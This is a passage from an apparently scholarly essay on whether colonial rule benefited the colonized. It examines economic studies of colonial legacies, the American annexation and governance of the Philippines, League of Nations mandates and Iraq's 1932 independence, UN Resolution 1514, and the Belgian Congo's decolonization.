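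The wind also brought merchants, and an island with a busy port might have prospered without colonial rule. The data also had serious errors. Bertram found that the Cook Islands, which supplied ten of the 80 cases, were listed with only 13 years of colonial rule, although New Zealand had governed them from 1901 to 1965. The data gave Mayotte and Futuna, two poor French islands, an income of $21,776 per head, when the usual figures were between $2,000 and $4,000. Both errors make colonial rule look better. Bertram thought the main finding might hold, because it also appeared in a separate set of larger countries. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009) kept it in the published article, which covered 81 islands.

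Feyrer and Sacerdote changed their explanation between drafts. In 2006 they reported that islands with valuable colonial exports were richer today. In their next draft (2007), they found no connection between new export crops and income, and stressed good government and schooling by missionaries. In both versions, years as a colony before 1700 made no difference, or at least did less good than later years. Bertram adds that islands that never became independent receive more aid per head and that their people can migrate more easily. These benefits come from belonging to a rich country, and voters in a territory can choose to keep them.

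A high average income on an island today also doesn't show that colonial rule benefited the people the colonizers found there, which is what a paternalist has to show. Guam had about 12,000 Chamorro inhabitants when Spanish missionaries settled there in 1668. War and disease reduced them to fewer than 4,000 by 1710. On many Caribbean islands the original population almost vanished, and today's residents descend from settlers, slaves and indentured workers.

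The same difficulty affects the most famous study in the field. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Europeans created different kinds of government in their colonies depending on whether they could survive there. They sent a few officials to extract what they could from places where malaria and yellow fever killed them, such as much of West Africa. They settled in safer places, such as New Zealand, and demanded secure property and limits on government. The economists used death rates among European soldiers, sailors and priests in 64 former colonies to predict how well each country protects property today, and through that its income. They concluded that the difference in institutions between Nigeria and Chile could account for a sevenfold difference in income.

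David Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, objected that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates borrowed from other countries, often on mistaken evidence. He also objected that the data combined rates for bishops and labourers with rates for soldiers on campaign, who die at higher rates, in a way that favoured the original argument. Once he corrected for this, the estimates became unreliable. In a reply under the same title, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) said that Albouy had thrown out almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, and that their result survived when they limited the influence of extreme death rates. The three won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. That October a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper* (2024), reported a colleague's view that many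 economists still doubted the data.

Even if Acemoglu and his colleagues are right, the successful colonies in their account are mostly those where settlers took the land and built good institutions for themselves. Mill's dependencies, where a few foreign officials ruled a large native population, belong to the less successful group.

Java is an example of that other group. From 1830 the Dutch colonial government made Javanese villagers grow sugar and other crops for export to raise revenue for the Netherlands, and it had factories built to process the cane. In a 2020 study, Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken compared places near 94 of these factories with similar places along the same rivers where the Dutch could have built one but did not. The areas near factories are now more industrial, better educated and richer. They also compared villages on either side of the boundaries that decided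 who had to grow cane, and found more schools in the villages that did.

The factories may have drawn roads and workers away from other parts of Java, in which case the island as a whole gained less than the places near the factories did. Pim de Zwart, Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Auke Rijpma (2022) found higher death rates where the government demanded more forced labour, and estimated that deaths in the late 1870s would have been 10 to 30 per cent higher if the Dutch had not dismantled the system. The Dutch case shows that colonial rule can leave something useful behind even when the rulers do not intend to improve anyone's life.

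Mill expected foreign rule to prepare a people to govern itself, as well as to bring roads and factories. The political scientists Alexander Lee and Jack Paine (2019) compared former British colonies with other countries and found them considerably more democratic just after independence. British colonies had usually held elections for longer before the British left. The lead shrank over the following decades, as other countries became more democratic and many former British colonies did not. This is evidence that British rule prepared colonies for democracy better than French or Portuguese rule did, but the British did not choose their colonies at random, and an advantage that fades within a couple of generations is much less than defenders of the empire promised.

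### What a comparison between colonies leaves out

Most of these studies compare colonized places with one another, so they cannot show whether people there would have been better off without colonial rule. Feyrer and Sacerdote compare longer with shorter colonial rule, Dell and Olken compare places within one colony, and Acemoglu and his colleagues compare settler colonies with extractive ones. Iyer says her study cannot show what would have happened in India without the British, because the princely states were under British control too.

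The findings on length of rule also conflict. On small islands, more years of colonial rule are associated with higher incomes. Within British India, according to a study by Shilpi Kapur and Sukkoo Kim that Bertram summarizes, a longer period of British rule was associated with worse economic performance. These findings could both be true, because a few thousand islanders with a resident governor and a mission school may have had a very different experience from millions of peasants whom the government saw mainly as taxpayers. If so, colonial rule has no general effect to measure, and a defender of empire has to argue each case separately.

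Colonies are hard to compare with countries that stayed independent, because those countries were few and unusual. Some were hard to conquer, and others stayed independent because two empires wanted a buffer between them. Empires still constrained them. Siam, now Thailand, had to accept foreign courts and low tariffs, much as Japan did. Still, about 31 per cent of Siamese over the age of ten could read in 1937, when fewer than one in six Indians could. Nepal also kept its own government, but its literacy rate was only about 5 per cent in the early 1950s, well below India's.

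## The American debate over ruling the Philippines

In 1899 and 1900 Americans argued about whether to rule the Philippines in the Senate, in magazines and in a presidential election. Unlike Britain in India, the United States later passed a law setting a timetable for its departure, and it left on schedule. A reader can therefore follow one promise of temporary rule from the first speeches to the handover.

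### The treaty, the republic and the war

The United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in April 1898, and Congress promised at the outset to leave Cuba to the Cubans. It made no such promise about the Philippines. Commodore George Dewey destroyed the Spanish squadron in Manila Bay, and an American ship brought back Emilio Aguinaldo, the exiled leader of an earlier revolt against Spain. Aguinaldo declared Philippine independence in June. In August the Spanish surrendered Manila to the Americans after a staged battle, while Filipino forces were kept out of the city, according to the introduction to *Excerpt from Aguinaldo's Case Against The United States*.

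Spain ceded the islands to the United States for $20 million in the Treaty of Paris, signed on 10 December 1898. No Filipino took part in the talks. Two days after the signing, Aguinaldo's envoy, Felipe Agoncillo, issued a *Protest Against the Treaty of Paris*, arguing that Spain could not transfer rights it no longer had.

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and former president Grover Cleveland petitioned against it, according to PBS's *Interactive Timeline*. According to Weapons and Warfare, William Jennings Bryan, the leading Democrat, opposed annexation but urged his supporters to ratify. He wanted to end the war with Spain and then free the islands. Fighting broke out between American and Filipino troops near Manila on 4 February 1899, and a press cable in Papers Past's *Ratified at Last* reported that the fighting "practically decided"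 two doubtful votes. On 6 February the Senate ratified the treaty by 57 votes to 27, one more than it needed.

The Senate also rejected two milder options. On the same day, senators voted 53 to 30 against an amendment under which Spain would have given up the Philippines on the same terms as Cuba (Voteview's *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 348*). Eight days later they split 29 to 29 on a resolution promising independence once the Filipinos had a stable government, and Vice President Garret Hobart cast the deciding vote against it.

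By then the Filipinos had a republic. A congress in the town of Malolos had written a constitution, which Aguinaldo proclaimed in January 1899. It created a single elected assembly that chose the president and could hold ministers to account. It also provided for a bill of rights, separation of church and state, and free compulsory primary schooling. This is good evidence that Filipinos were capable of governing themselves, but it is not conclusive. Local notables had elected some of the congress's delegates, and Aguinaldo had appointed others. In June 1899 assassins killed Antonio Luna, Aguinaldo's ablest general, and Country Studies mentions a rumour that Aguinaldo ordered it. Because of the war, there was almost no chance to put the constitution into practice, so nobody can say how the republic would have governed in peace.

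The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Philippine Insurrection* puts the dead at more than 4,200 Americans, about 20,000 Filipino fighters, and as many as 200,000 civilians, from violence, famine and disease. The civilian figure is uncertain, partly because it is hard to decide how many deaths from the 1902 cholera epidemic to blame on the war. The University of Michigan's *Filipinos During the War* notes that the Filipino historian Luzviminda Francisco puts civilian deaths at a million or more. The American historian John Gates concluded from Spanish and American censuses that the war could have caused at most 321,000 deaths.

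Some of the killing was deliberate. The University of Michigan quotes a corporal, Richard O'Brien, whose commander said as they approached a village that there would be no prisoners. O'Brien understood this as an order to shoot "every living thing in sight, man, woman or child". Filipino fighters also tortured prisoners and terrorized civilians who helped the Americans. President Theodore Roosevelt declared the war over on 4 July 1902. The historian Paul Kramer recounts in *Race-Making and Colonial Violence in the U.S. Empire* that Roosevelt defended the war that year as part of the advance of civilization, which he said had always been "liable to dark abuses".

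### The case for keeping the islands

In the *Benevolent Assimilation Proclamation of 1898*, McKinley claimed that the defeat of the Spanish at Manila had "practically effected the conquest of the Philippine Islands", but American troops held little beyond the city. General Elwell Otis, their commander, feared that Filipinos would resent the references to American sovereignty and evidently did not expect them to consent to McKinley's terms, so he published a softer version. In *The Benevolent Assimilation Proclamation* of 4 January 1899, he told them that the Americans had come "as friends". Another officer released the original, so Filipinos could compare the two.

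Albert Beveridge, a new Republican senator from Indiana who had toured the islands, made the fullest case for annexation in January 1900. He made the paternalist argument that Filipinos were children who could not govern themselves. He said that most of those he met did not understand what it meant to take part in any government, and that educated men had assured him employers would tell their workers how to vote. He thought it "barely possible" that a thousand men in the archipelago were capable of self-government "in the Anglo-Saxon sense", according to *Senator Alfred Beveridge (R-Indiana)*. He proposed honest American administrators, compulsory schools, and councils that could at first only advise.

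His interviews were evidence that a few landowners might dominate a Filipino republic. But parts of the United States would have failed the same test. Employers and party bosses controlled many American votes, and southern states were then taking the vote away from black citizens.

The commercial argument came earlier in the speech and was more specific. Beveridge (1900), in *U.S. Senator Albert J. Beveridge speaks on the Philippine Question*, called China "our natural customer" and the islands a base at its door. He also wanted customs duties that would stop cheaper foreign goods from displacing American ones in the Philippines. Filipinos would therefore have paid more for imports to help American exporters, which is the kind of self-dealing that courts forbid a guardian.

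He also argued on strategic grounds that whoever ruled the Pacific would rule the world, and that every other "progressive nation" was ready to take the islands if the Americans left. Many supporters of annexation feared that Germany or Japan would do so. This fear gave them their best argument that American rule was necessary, since the alternative might have been a worse empire. Carl Schurz, a German-born former senator, answered that the powers could agree to treat the islands as neutral, as they did Belgium and Switzerland.

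The three arguments required different lengths of American rule. Beveridge spoke of developing Filipinos "gradually toward self-government", but he had opened by saying that the Philippines were "ours forever". He also said that Anglo-Saxons had taken a thousand years to reach self-government. On that timetable, the condition for ending American rule could hardly ever be met.

### The case against

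George Hoar of Massachusetts, a Republican like Beveridge, replied at once (Miami University, *1900 Beveridge and Hoar Senate speeches on US rule in the Philippines*, 2025). He complained that he had not heard the words "right", "justice", "duty" or "freedom". This was unfair, because Beveridge had repeatedly spoken of duty, but Hoar was right that wealth and power took up much of the speech.

The American Anti-Imperialist League opposed ruling the Filipinos without their consent, an objection that applied however well the Americans would govern. In its platform of October 1899, reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *American Anti-Imperialist League, 1899*, the League held that all men "of whatever race or color" have a right to liberty, and quoted Abraham Lincoln's remark that "no man is good enough to govern another man without that other's consent".

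Beveridge answered that the Declaration of Independence treats consent as only one means to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, and that people who do not understand government cannot consent to it. He also asked how anyone who denied self-government to American Indians could grant it to Malays. The question was awkward for Schurz, who had overseen Indian affairs as interior secretary. But it showed only that some critics were inconsistent, which they could correct by admitting that the United States had wronged the Indians too. Bryan, running for president in 1900, objected that if capable peoples may seize and govern incapable ones, government rests on force alone, since the strong will decide who is capable.

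Some opponents also feared for the United States itself. William Graham Sumner, a Yale sociologist, called his 1899 lecture "The Conquest of the United States by Spain" because he thought the Americans had beaten Spain in battle and then adopted its ideas. He observed that every civilized nation talks grandly of its civilizing mission and finds the others' talk absurd. The League complained of censorship and of jobs given as political rewards, and declared that it resented the betrayal of American institutions "more deeply" than the bloodshed in the islands. Constant had predicted that arbitrary power abroad would spread to government at home, and the League thought this was already happening. This objection alone would not rule out a colony that left American government unharmed.

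Other opponents did not want Filipinos as fellow citizens. In 1899 Schurz described giving "Malays and Tagals" a share in American government as alarming. The Democratic platform of 1900 combined the two worries, stating that Filipinos could not be citizens "without endangering our civilization" or subjects without endangering the American form of government. The racist objection was the easiest to satisfy, because in 1901 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to govern newly acquired islands without making them fully part of the United States. The country could therefore rule Filipinos and still keep them out of its politics.

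Mark Twain attacked the conduct of the war in the Philippines. He had supported fighting Spain to free Cuba, but in "To the Person Sitting in Darkness" (1901) he wrote that there must be two Americas, one that frees the captive and another that takes his new freedom away and kills him for his land. By then McKinley had beaten Bryan in the 1900 presidential election. Voters were also choosing between the two candidates' currency policies, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the Philippines, and Filipinos had no vote in it.

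### What Filipinos said about their own capacity

In *Aguinaldo's Case Against the United States*, published in the North American Review in September 1899, an unnamed representative of Aguinaldo disputed the claim that Filipinos were incapable of governing themselves. He pointed out that people could have said the same of Japan fifty or sixty years before, and of the Americans when they rebelled against Britain. Admiral Dewey had also telegraphed Washington in June 1898 that the Filipinos were "more capable of self government than the natives of Cuba", to whom Congress had promised independence. Dewey had known the Filipinos for only a few weeks, but he was not trying to help Aguinaldo's case.

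The same writer complained that American newspapers described Filipinos "as if we were Africans or Mohawk Indians". He thus accepted that some peoples ranked below others, and objected only to where Filipinos were ranked. Kramer finds that educated Filipinos had long sought recognition as civilized, first from Spain and then from the United States. This was a reasonable tactic, but it left Americans to judge whether Filipinos were civilized.

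Apolinario Mabini, a lawyer, was Aguinaldo's prime minister until May 1899. He wrote at least twice to an American commission asking for an armistice, according to Batangas History's *Apolinario Mabini's Letters to the Philippine Commission* (2019). The Americans refused and captured him that December. He answered questions from General Joseph Wheeler in *Contestaciones y Consideraciones*. There he asked for a government that respected individual freedom and helped the country develop, and rejected one imposed from outside.

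In 1900 Mabini wrote to General Franklin Bell that Filipinos knew they could not defeat the United States by force, but were fighting to show that they understood their rights. Mill's test of whether a people was fit for freedom was its willingness to face danger for it, and by that test the war was evidence that the Filipinos were fit. Roosevelt, however, classed Mabini with "South American revolutionists" who had harmed their own countries, in a letter to Hoar that the Inquirer's *Mabini in America* (2014) reprints.

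In exile on Guam, Mabini wrote a history of the revolution in which he blamed its failure on bad leadership, above all on Aguinaldo's ambition and the killing of Luna. He thought this showed that Filipinos had chosen the wrong leader, but he did not think it gave another nation the right to choose for them.

Some Filipinos disagreed with him. Around 15,000 served on the American side, and in 1900 a group of wealthy professionals in Manila founded a party that wanted the islands to become an American state. A former member of Aguinaldo's cabinet told a committee of Congress that 85 per cent of the people were illiterate and that independence was not yet advisable (Utah Digital Newspapers). He had surrendered to the Americans by then and had reason to please them, but the danger he saw from nearby Russia and Japan was real.

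### Schools and elections

American teachers began arriving in large numbers in 1901, and they taught in English. In the 1903 census, about a fifth of the Christian population aged ten or over could read and write, and roughly another quarter could read but not write. By 1939 nearly half the population over ten could read and write, and more than a quarter spoke English. This was a better record than Britain's in India or independent Siam's, although Spanish rule and Filipinos' own efforts had given the islands a head start. A 1925 survey found that most children left school by the fourth grade, before their English was much use to them.

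The introduction to a book by the Filipino political scientist Maximo Kalaw describes American teachers who tried to convince pupils that Filipinos were destined to stay under American control forever. Kalaw attended these schools and then argued for independence, as many English-educated Indians did for India.

The Americans also held elections much sooner than the British did in India. Filipinos elected a national assembly in 1907. Only about 105,000 men registered, out of a population of some eight million, because the law required voters to own property, be literate in English or Spanish, or have held office. During the war the American government had made even peaceful advocacy of independence a crime. Once candidates could campaign for independence, its supporters won most of the seats. After that, nobody could plausibly claim that the educated minority consented to indefinite American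 rule.

### From the pledge of 1916 to independence

The Democrats had opposed annexation, and they acted on this after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1912. Governor-General Francis Burton Harrison cut the number of Americans in the islands' civil service from about 2,600 to about 600. In the Jones Act of 1916, Congress gave Filipinos an elected senate and promised independence "as soon as a stable government can be established". The United States Senate had first voted for independence within four years, with Vice President Thomas Marshall breaking the tie, but the House refused to set a date. The pledge suggests that anti-imperialist principle had some effect on policy, but not enough to make Congress give up control over the timing.

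Congress had left the test of readiness for independence vague and kept the right to decide whether Filipinos had passed it. In December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson reported that they had met the condition and that the United States should now keep its promise. His Republican successor, Warren Harding, sent two former officials to investigate, and they advised that Filipinos needed time to master the powers they already had. Filipino government had changed little between the two reports, but a different party now held the White House. The test gave Filipinos no reliable way to end American rule, and Japan and China had faced a similar problem with the treaty powers.

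The Depression pushed Congress toward granting Philippine independence after Filipino petitions had failed to do so. Philippine sugar and coconut oil entered the United States free of duty, and American beet growers, dairy farmers and cottonseed producers blamed them for low prices. In 1929 farm groups asked for tariffs on Philippine goods, but their opponents thought it unfair to tax people under the American flag as foreigners. Independence would remove that objection by making Filipinos foreigners, so the farm groups campaigned for it. Labour unions that wanted to stop Filipino immigration joined them, as did American banks with money in Cuban sugar.

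Congress passed an independence act in January 1933 over President Herbert Hoover's veto. The Philippine legislature rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept military bases. A revised law, the Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934, set up a self-governing commonwealth for ten years, with independence to follow. It immediately limited duty-free imports of Philippine sugar and coconut oil, phased in export taxes later, and cut Filipino immigration to fifty people a year. These clauses are strong evidence that Congress was trying to please American farmers and opponents of Filipino immigration. Farm pressure explains why Congress acted in the 1930s, when it had found no new evidence that Filipinos were ready for independence. It does not explain everything, because Filipino leaders had lobbied in Washington for years, and the 1916 pledge let farm-state politicians present their votes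 as honouring a promise.

By 1907 there was also a strategic argument for leaving. Beveridge had valued the islands as a fortress, but Roosevelt was now calling them America's "heel of Achilles", because Japan could attack them more easily than the United States could defend them. Japan attacked in December 1941 and occupied the islands until 1945. The United States still granted the Philippines independence on schedule, on 4 July 1946.

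Much of Manila was in ruins, and the new republic needed American money to rebuild. Congress withheld the larger payments for war damage until the Philippines accepted a trade agreement that tied its currency to the dollar and gave Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit the country's natural resources. The Philippine constitution reserved those rights for Filipinos, so the agreement needed an amendment, which voters approved in 1947. That year the United States also obtained a ninety-nine-year agreement on military bases, which let it keep pursuing its strategic aims without governing the Philippines.

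## Readiness for self-government and the end of colonial rule

In the Philippines, the US Congress set the test for independence and decided when Filipinos had passed it. The victors of the First World War instead agreed to govern the territories they took from Germany and the Ottoman Empire under the supervision of the new League of Nations. In doing so, they wrote readiness, the level of development a people must supposedly reach before it may govern itself, into an international treaty.

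### The mandates

*Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, reprinted by the United Nations, describes the inhabitants of the territories it covers as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world, and calls their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would act as their tutors on the League's behalf. This was trusteeship, in which an outside power rules a people and claims to act for them as a guardian acts for a ward. Each territory was called a mandate, and the state that governed it was called the mandatory.

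The mandatory's powers depended on how developed the drafters thought the people were. Officials soon called the three classes A, B and C.

| Class | Territories | Terms in Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Palestine with Transjordan, Syria with Lebanon | Provisionally independent, with "administrative advice and assistance" until they can stand alone |
| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, and Togoland and Cameroon, which Britain and France had each divided | Full administration by the mandatory, which must ban abuses such as the slave trade and allow other League members to trade |
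| C | South West Africa, Western Samoa, New Guinea, Nauru and Japan's Pacific islands | Government under the mandatory's own laws, as "integral portions of its territory" |

No one examined these peoples before sorting them into classes of mandate. The drafters justified class C partly by small populations, remoteness and closeness to the country that would govern them, none of which shows that people cannot govern themselves. The class was a compromise with South Africa, Australia and New Zealand, which had wanted to annex the German colonies they had captured.

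Article 22 also required the wishes of the class A communities to be "a principal consideration" in choosing their mandatory power. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and reported strong support for independence and strong opposition to France. France took the mandate anyway, and in July 1920 its army drove out the Arab government in Damascus.

### What the Permanent Mandates Commission could do

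The Permanent Mandates Commission first met in 1921. It began with nine members, most from countries without mandates. They sat as individual experts, but several had governed colonies. Each mandatory power sent a yearly report, and the members questioned an official from its government about it. They then sent their observations to the League Council. The League published the minutes, so governments had to defend their conduct on the record.

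Members of the League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission depended on the mandatory powers for most of their information. They did not visit the territories or hear petitioners in person. Inhabitants could petition the Commission only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. The Commission could advise the League Council but could not give orders, and three mandatory powers, Britain, France and Japan, held permanent seats on the Council.

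In 1922 South African forces bombed the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa who had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred of them. The League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission criticized the administration, but South Africa went on governing the territory.

Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant set no date or procedure for ending a mandate, and no test of when a people could stand alone. The Permanent Mandates Commission had to devise a test when Britain announced in November 1929 that it would propose Iraq for League membership in 1932.

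### Iraq passes the test

Britain had occupied Iraq during the war, put down a large revolt in 1920 and made Faisal, an Arab prince from the Hejaz, king the following year. According to Evans, in *The Emancipation of Iraq from the Mandates System*, the League applied general principles for ending a mandate for the first time in this case. Under the criteria that the Council adopted in September 1931, a territory needed:

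- a settled government that could keep essential services running;
- the ability to protect its territory and independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout the country;
- enough revenue for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to all.

The new state also had to guarantee the rights of minorities, foreigners and missionaries, and honour its debts. Much of this resembled the old standard of civilization. The conditions did not require that the government be elected or that the people want it.

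Commission members doubted that Iraq met the criteria, but they could not check this independently. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, told them in June 1931 that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of their confidence. The members relied heavily on that assurance when they approved the end of the mandate, and Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932.

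Britain had an interest in vouching for Iraq's readiness, because a treaty the two had signed in 1930 let it keep air bases there after independence. According to *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Susan Pedersen, a historian of the mandates, Britain kept control of crucial economic concessions and military rights while escaping "irritating international scrutiny". Of the fourteen mandates, only Iraq became an independent state under the League. Syria was in the same class, but France's parliament never ratified a similar treaty that French and Syrian leaders had signed in 1936, and Syria remained a mandate into the Second World War. The difference between the two countries owed more to what Britain and France wanted than to any measured difference in readiness.

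The Assyrians, a Christian minority, had reason to fear British withdrawal. Many were refugees from Turkey, and Britain had recruited them into a force that helped to police Iraq, which made other Iraqis resent them. Their leaders had petitioned the League for autonomy without success. In August 1933, ten months after independence, fighting broke out between armed Assyrians and the Iraqi army. Soldiers then killed several hundred unarmed Assyrians at the village of Simele and elsewhere. Estimates of the total death toll range from about six hundred to several thousand.

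The killings are strong evidence that Iraq did not meet the condition of equal justice for all, and that Britain's assurance did little for the people it was meant to protect. They are weaker evidence for continued British rule, because Britain had bombed Iraqi villages in the 1920s to enforce the government's authority, built up the army, and left the Assyrians exposed. History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State* also links the army's later use against Iraqis to foreign forces acting with impunity in Iraq during the first decade of independence.

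### From the Charter to Resolution 1514

The founders of the United Nations kept the idea of tutelage in 1945 and extended it to every colony. Under Article 73 of the UN Charter, states with colonies accepted a "sacred trust" to develop self-government there, according to the people's "varying stages of advancement". The colonial powers had to report on economic, social and educational conditions, but not on politics. Under Article 76, the former mandates and other trust territories were to progress towards "self-government or independence". A Trusteeship Council could send missions to these territories and hear petitioners directly, neither of which the League's Commission had done.

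After the Second World War, the United Nations could sometimes set a date for a colony's independence. In 1949 the General Assembly gave Italy ten years to prepare its former colony of Somaliland for independence, which came in July 1960. Italy had lost the colony in the war, so it could not insist on judging readiness for itself. Britain had more say over Tanganyika. When a UN mission suggested in 1954 that the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years, Britain objected to setting such a timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, much sooner than the mission had suggested.

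By then, many former colonies were members of the United Nations, and seventeen new states joined in the autumn of 1960 alone. That September, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the General Assembly to declare an immediate end to colonial rule. According to the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, forty-three Asian and African states wrote their own text, partly to keep the question out of the Cold War. Their text became Resolution 1514, in the third paragraph of which the United Nations declared that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

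The sponsors disagreed about how much this ruled out. One said a pretext meant "fabricated grounds of unpreparedness", which would still allow delay if a territory really was unprepared. India's delegate, another sponsor, said no ground could justify delay. His reading fits better with the fifth paragraph, which called for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations". But that paragraph did not demand immediate independence, and the Assembly voted 47 to 29, with 22 abstentions, against a Soviet amendment that would have required independence everywhere by the end of 1961.

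### The nine abstentions

The UN General Assembly passed the resolution on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to 0. The Assembly's *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960) lists nine abstentions: Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States.

The British delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, accepted that unpreparedness should not be a pretext for delaying independence, but wanted the resolution to call for preparation. He thought each people should settle the timing with the power that governed it. Britain had earlier pointed out that 29 of its territories had fewer than a million inhabitants each, and that their people had to think carefully about what form of independence would suit them. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, complained that the third paragraph could make preparation seem "wholly irrelevant", when it was "a matter of elementary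 prudence". He also thought some peoples might do better with self-government inside a larger state.

Wadsworth's arguments did not decide the American vote. The United States had intended to vote for the resolution until five days before it, when the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower that a vote in favour would discourage everyone working for British colonial policy, and that the resolution had "no connection with reality" (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Eisenhower told his secretary of state that "a question arises when our strongest ally feels this way", and that evening he ordered an abstention. Wadsworth disliked the decision. In his reply to Macmillan, Eisenhower blamed the wording of certain paragraphs and said he supported the sponsors' general principles.

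Portugal's delegate said that the Assembly had not discussed the text carefully enough and that the text should have condemned Soviet domination. Portugal also denied that its African territories were colonies, because it regarded them as provinces. Australia had argued in the debate that colonial rule was a necessary transition and that New Guinea's terrain made progress unusually slow.

The other abstainers' votes are harder to explain from their statements, though most had territory at stake. France was fighting a war to keep Algeria, Belgium still ruled Ruanda-Urundi, Spain had African possessions, and South Africa refused to put South West Africa under UN trusteeship. The Dominican Republic had no colonies, and its reason is unclear. In the House of Commons, a member complained that Britain was "in bad company" with Portugal, Spain and South Africa. Edward Heath replied for the government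 that it had done what it believed to be right (Hansard, 1960).

### Why a ruler makes a poor examiner

Suppose a driving instructor may use his pupil's car until the pupil passes. He gives the only lessons the pupil is allowed to take, and he writes and marks the test. If the pupil fails for twenty years, we can conclude very little about the pupil. He may be a bad driver, but the instructor, who benefits from his failure, may also have taught him badly or marked him unfairly.

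A colonial power usually had a stake in its own judgment of whether a people was ready for self-government. It kept its bases, posts and markets for as long as it judged them unready, and it decided how many of them went to secondary school or held senior office. It could also change the test, or leave it vague, as Congress did for the Philippines. As in Iraq, it could also declare a people ready too easily once it had secured what it wanted by treaty. The objection to readiness tests is therefore that the ruler's judgment follows its interests, whether those favor keeping control or granting independence.

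An independent examiner would remove some of the bias, but would still have to know what to measure. He would also need evidence that did not come from the ruler, which the Mandates Commission lacked. Resolution 1541, which the Assembly passed the day after Resolution 1514, kept one test of readiness. A territory that wanted to merge with an independent state first had to reach "an advanced stage of self-government", so that its people could make a responsible choice. Unlike the older tests, which had kept people under their ruler, this one protected them from a ruler who might want to absorb them.

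Another objection is that people may learn self-government only by practising it. This would be a problem even if the colonial power judged their readiness honestly. Kant wrote in 1793 that nobody can ripen for freedom without first being free. In an essay of 1825, Macaulay compared politicians who want a people to be fit before it is free to a fool who "resolved not to go into the water till he had learnt to swim". He did not apply this to India, where he thought representative government was out of the question.

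The comparison with swimming does not by itself justify immediate independence, since beginners can start in shallow water. Elected town councils and ministries under a governor give people practice, which may be why former British colonies, where elections had usually begun earlier, started out more democratic than other former colonies. But a ruler who withholds even these cannot cite inexperience as a reason to stay. The comparison also overlooks the harm that a new government's failures can do to others, since a new swimmer endangers mainly himself. In Iraq, the Assyrians suffered from the failures of a government they had not wanted.

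### The Belgian Congo

The strongest reply to Resolution 1514 is that people die when a colonial power leaves before anyone can take over. Canada voted for the resolution, but its delegate warned that history "takes its own revenge" when interrupted too recklessly, and said that examples were easy to find. He was probably thinking of the Congo, which had become independent from Belgium less than six months earlier.

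In 1955 the Belgian academic A. A. J. van Bilsen proposed a thirty-year plan for Congolese independence, and many Belgian officials thought it recklessly fast. Riots in the capital, Léopoldville, in January 1959 changed their minds. A year later, at a conference in Brussels, the Belgian government and Congolese leaders agreed that the Congo would become independent on 30 June 1960, barely five months away.

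The Congo had about 14 million people and, by most accounts, fewer than thirty university graduates. Congolese held three of roughly 4,600 senior posts in the civil service. The army had no Congolese officers, and its Belgian commander told his men that independence would change nothing for them. They mutinied on 5 July. Belgium sent in troops without the Congolese government's consent, and the mining province of Katanga declared itself independent with Belgian help. By an often quoted estimate, around 100,000 people died in the fighting and rebellions of the next five years.

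The shortage of trained people made the crisis worse, but it does not show that the Congolese were incapable of learning. The Catholic Church had put several hundred Congolese through the long education required for the priesthood, while the army had not commissioned a single Congolese officer. Belgium had governed the Congo since 1908, but it opened the colony's first university only in 1954 and held the first municipal elections, in a few towns, in 1957. As a delegate argued in the Assembly's Fourth Committee, territories whose rulers had failed to equip them should have independence anyway and could then seek international help (United Nations).

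That argument shows that Belgium failed as a tutor, but the Congolese still needed protection from a collapsing state. By 1960 Belgium had at last begun to teach, and a few hundred Congolese were at university. A defender of delay can argue that five more years might have produced enough officials and officers to prevent the mutiny. This is the best case for waiting, and it may be right about the mutiny. But Belgium would have had to keep control for those five years. People in the lower Congo were already refusing to pay taxes, and France's war in Algeria showed that holding on might mean war. Portugal stayed in neighbouring Angola and fought a war there from 1961 to 1974, but civil war still followed independence.

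The number of graduates is also a poor predictor of how independence will turn out. India had tens of thousands of graduates and many officers of its own in 1947, yet hundreds of thousands of people died in the partition, after Britain brought its departure forward by ten months. Botswana had only 22 graduates at independence in 1966, and it stayed peaceful. But its population was much smaller than the Congo's, so it had far more graduates per head, and it kept many British officials on as employees. How the rulers leave, and whether they stay out afterwards, seems to matter at least as much as how many people they have taught.

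Tanganyika's soldiers also mutinied, in January 1964, over pay and their British officers. President Julius Nyerere asked Britain for help, and British marines disarmed the mutineers with few deaths. Within months, Nyerere replaced the marines with troops from Nigeria.

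## What colonized thinkers said against benevolent rule

People under colonial rule had been disputing the idea of readiness for generations before delegates argued about it at the United Nations in 1960. Some colonized writers accepted the standards their rulers used to justify themselves and showed that the rulers fell short of them, while others rejected the standards altogether. A colonial power could answer complaints about broken promises by keeping them, but that would not satisfy people who did not want what it had promised.

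### Naoroji's account of British rule

Dadabhai Naoroji, a cotton trader and teacher from Bombay, spent most of his career trying to persuade the British public that it was treating India unjustly. In 1892 voters in Central Finsbury, in London, elected him to the House of Commons.

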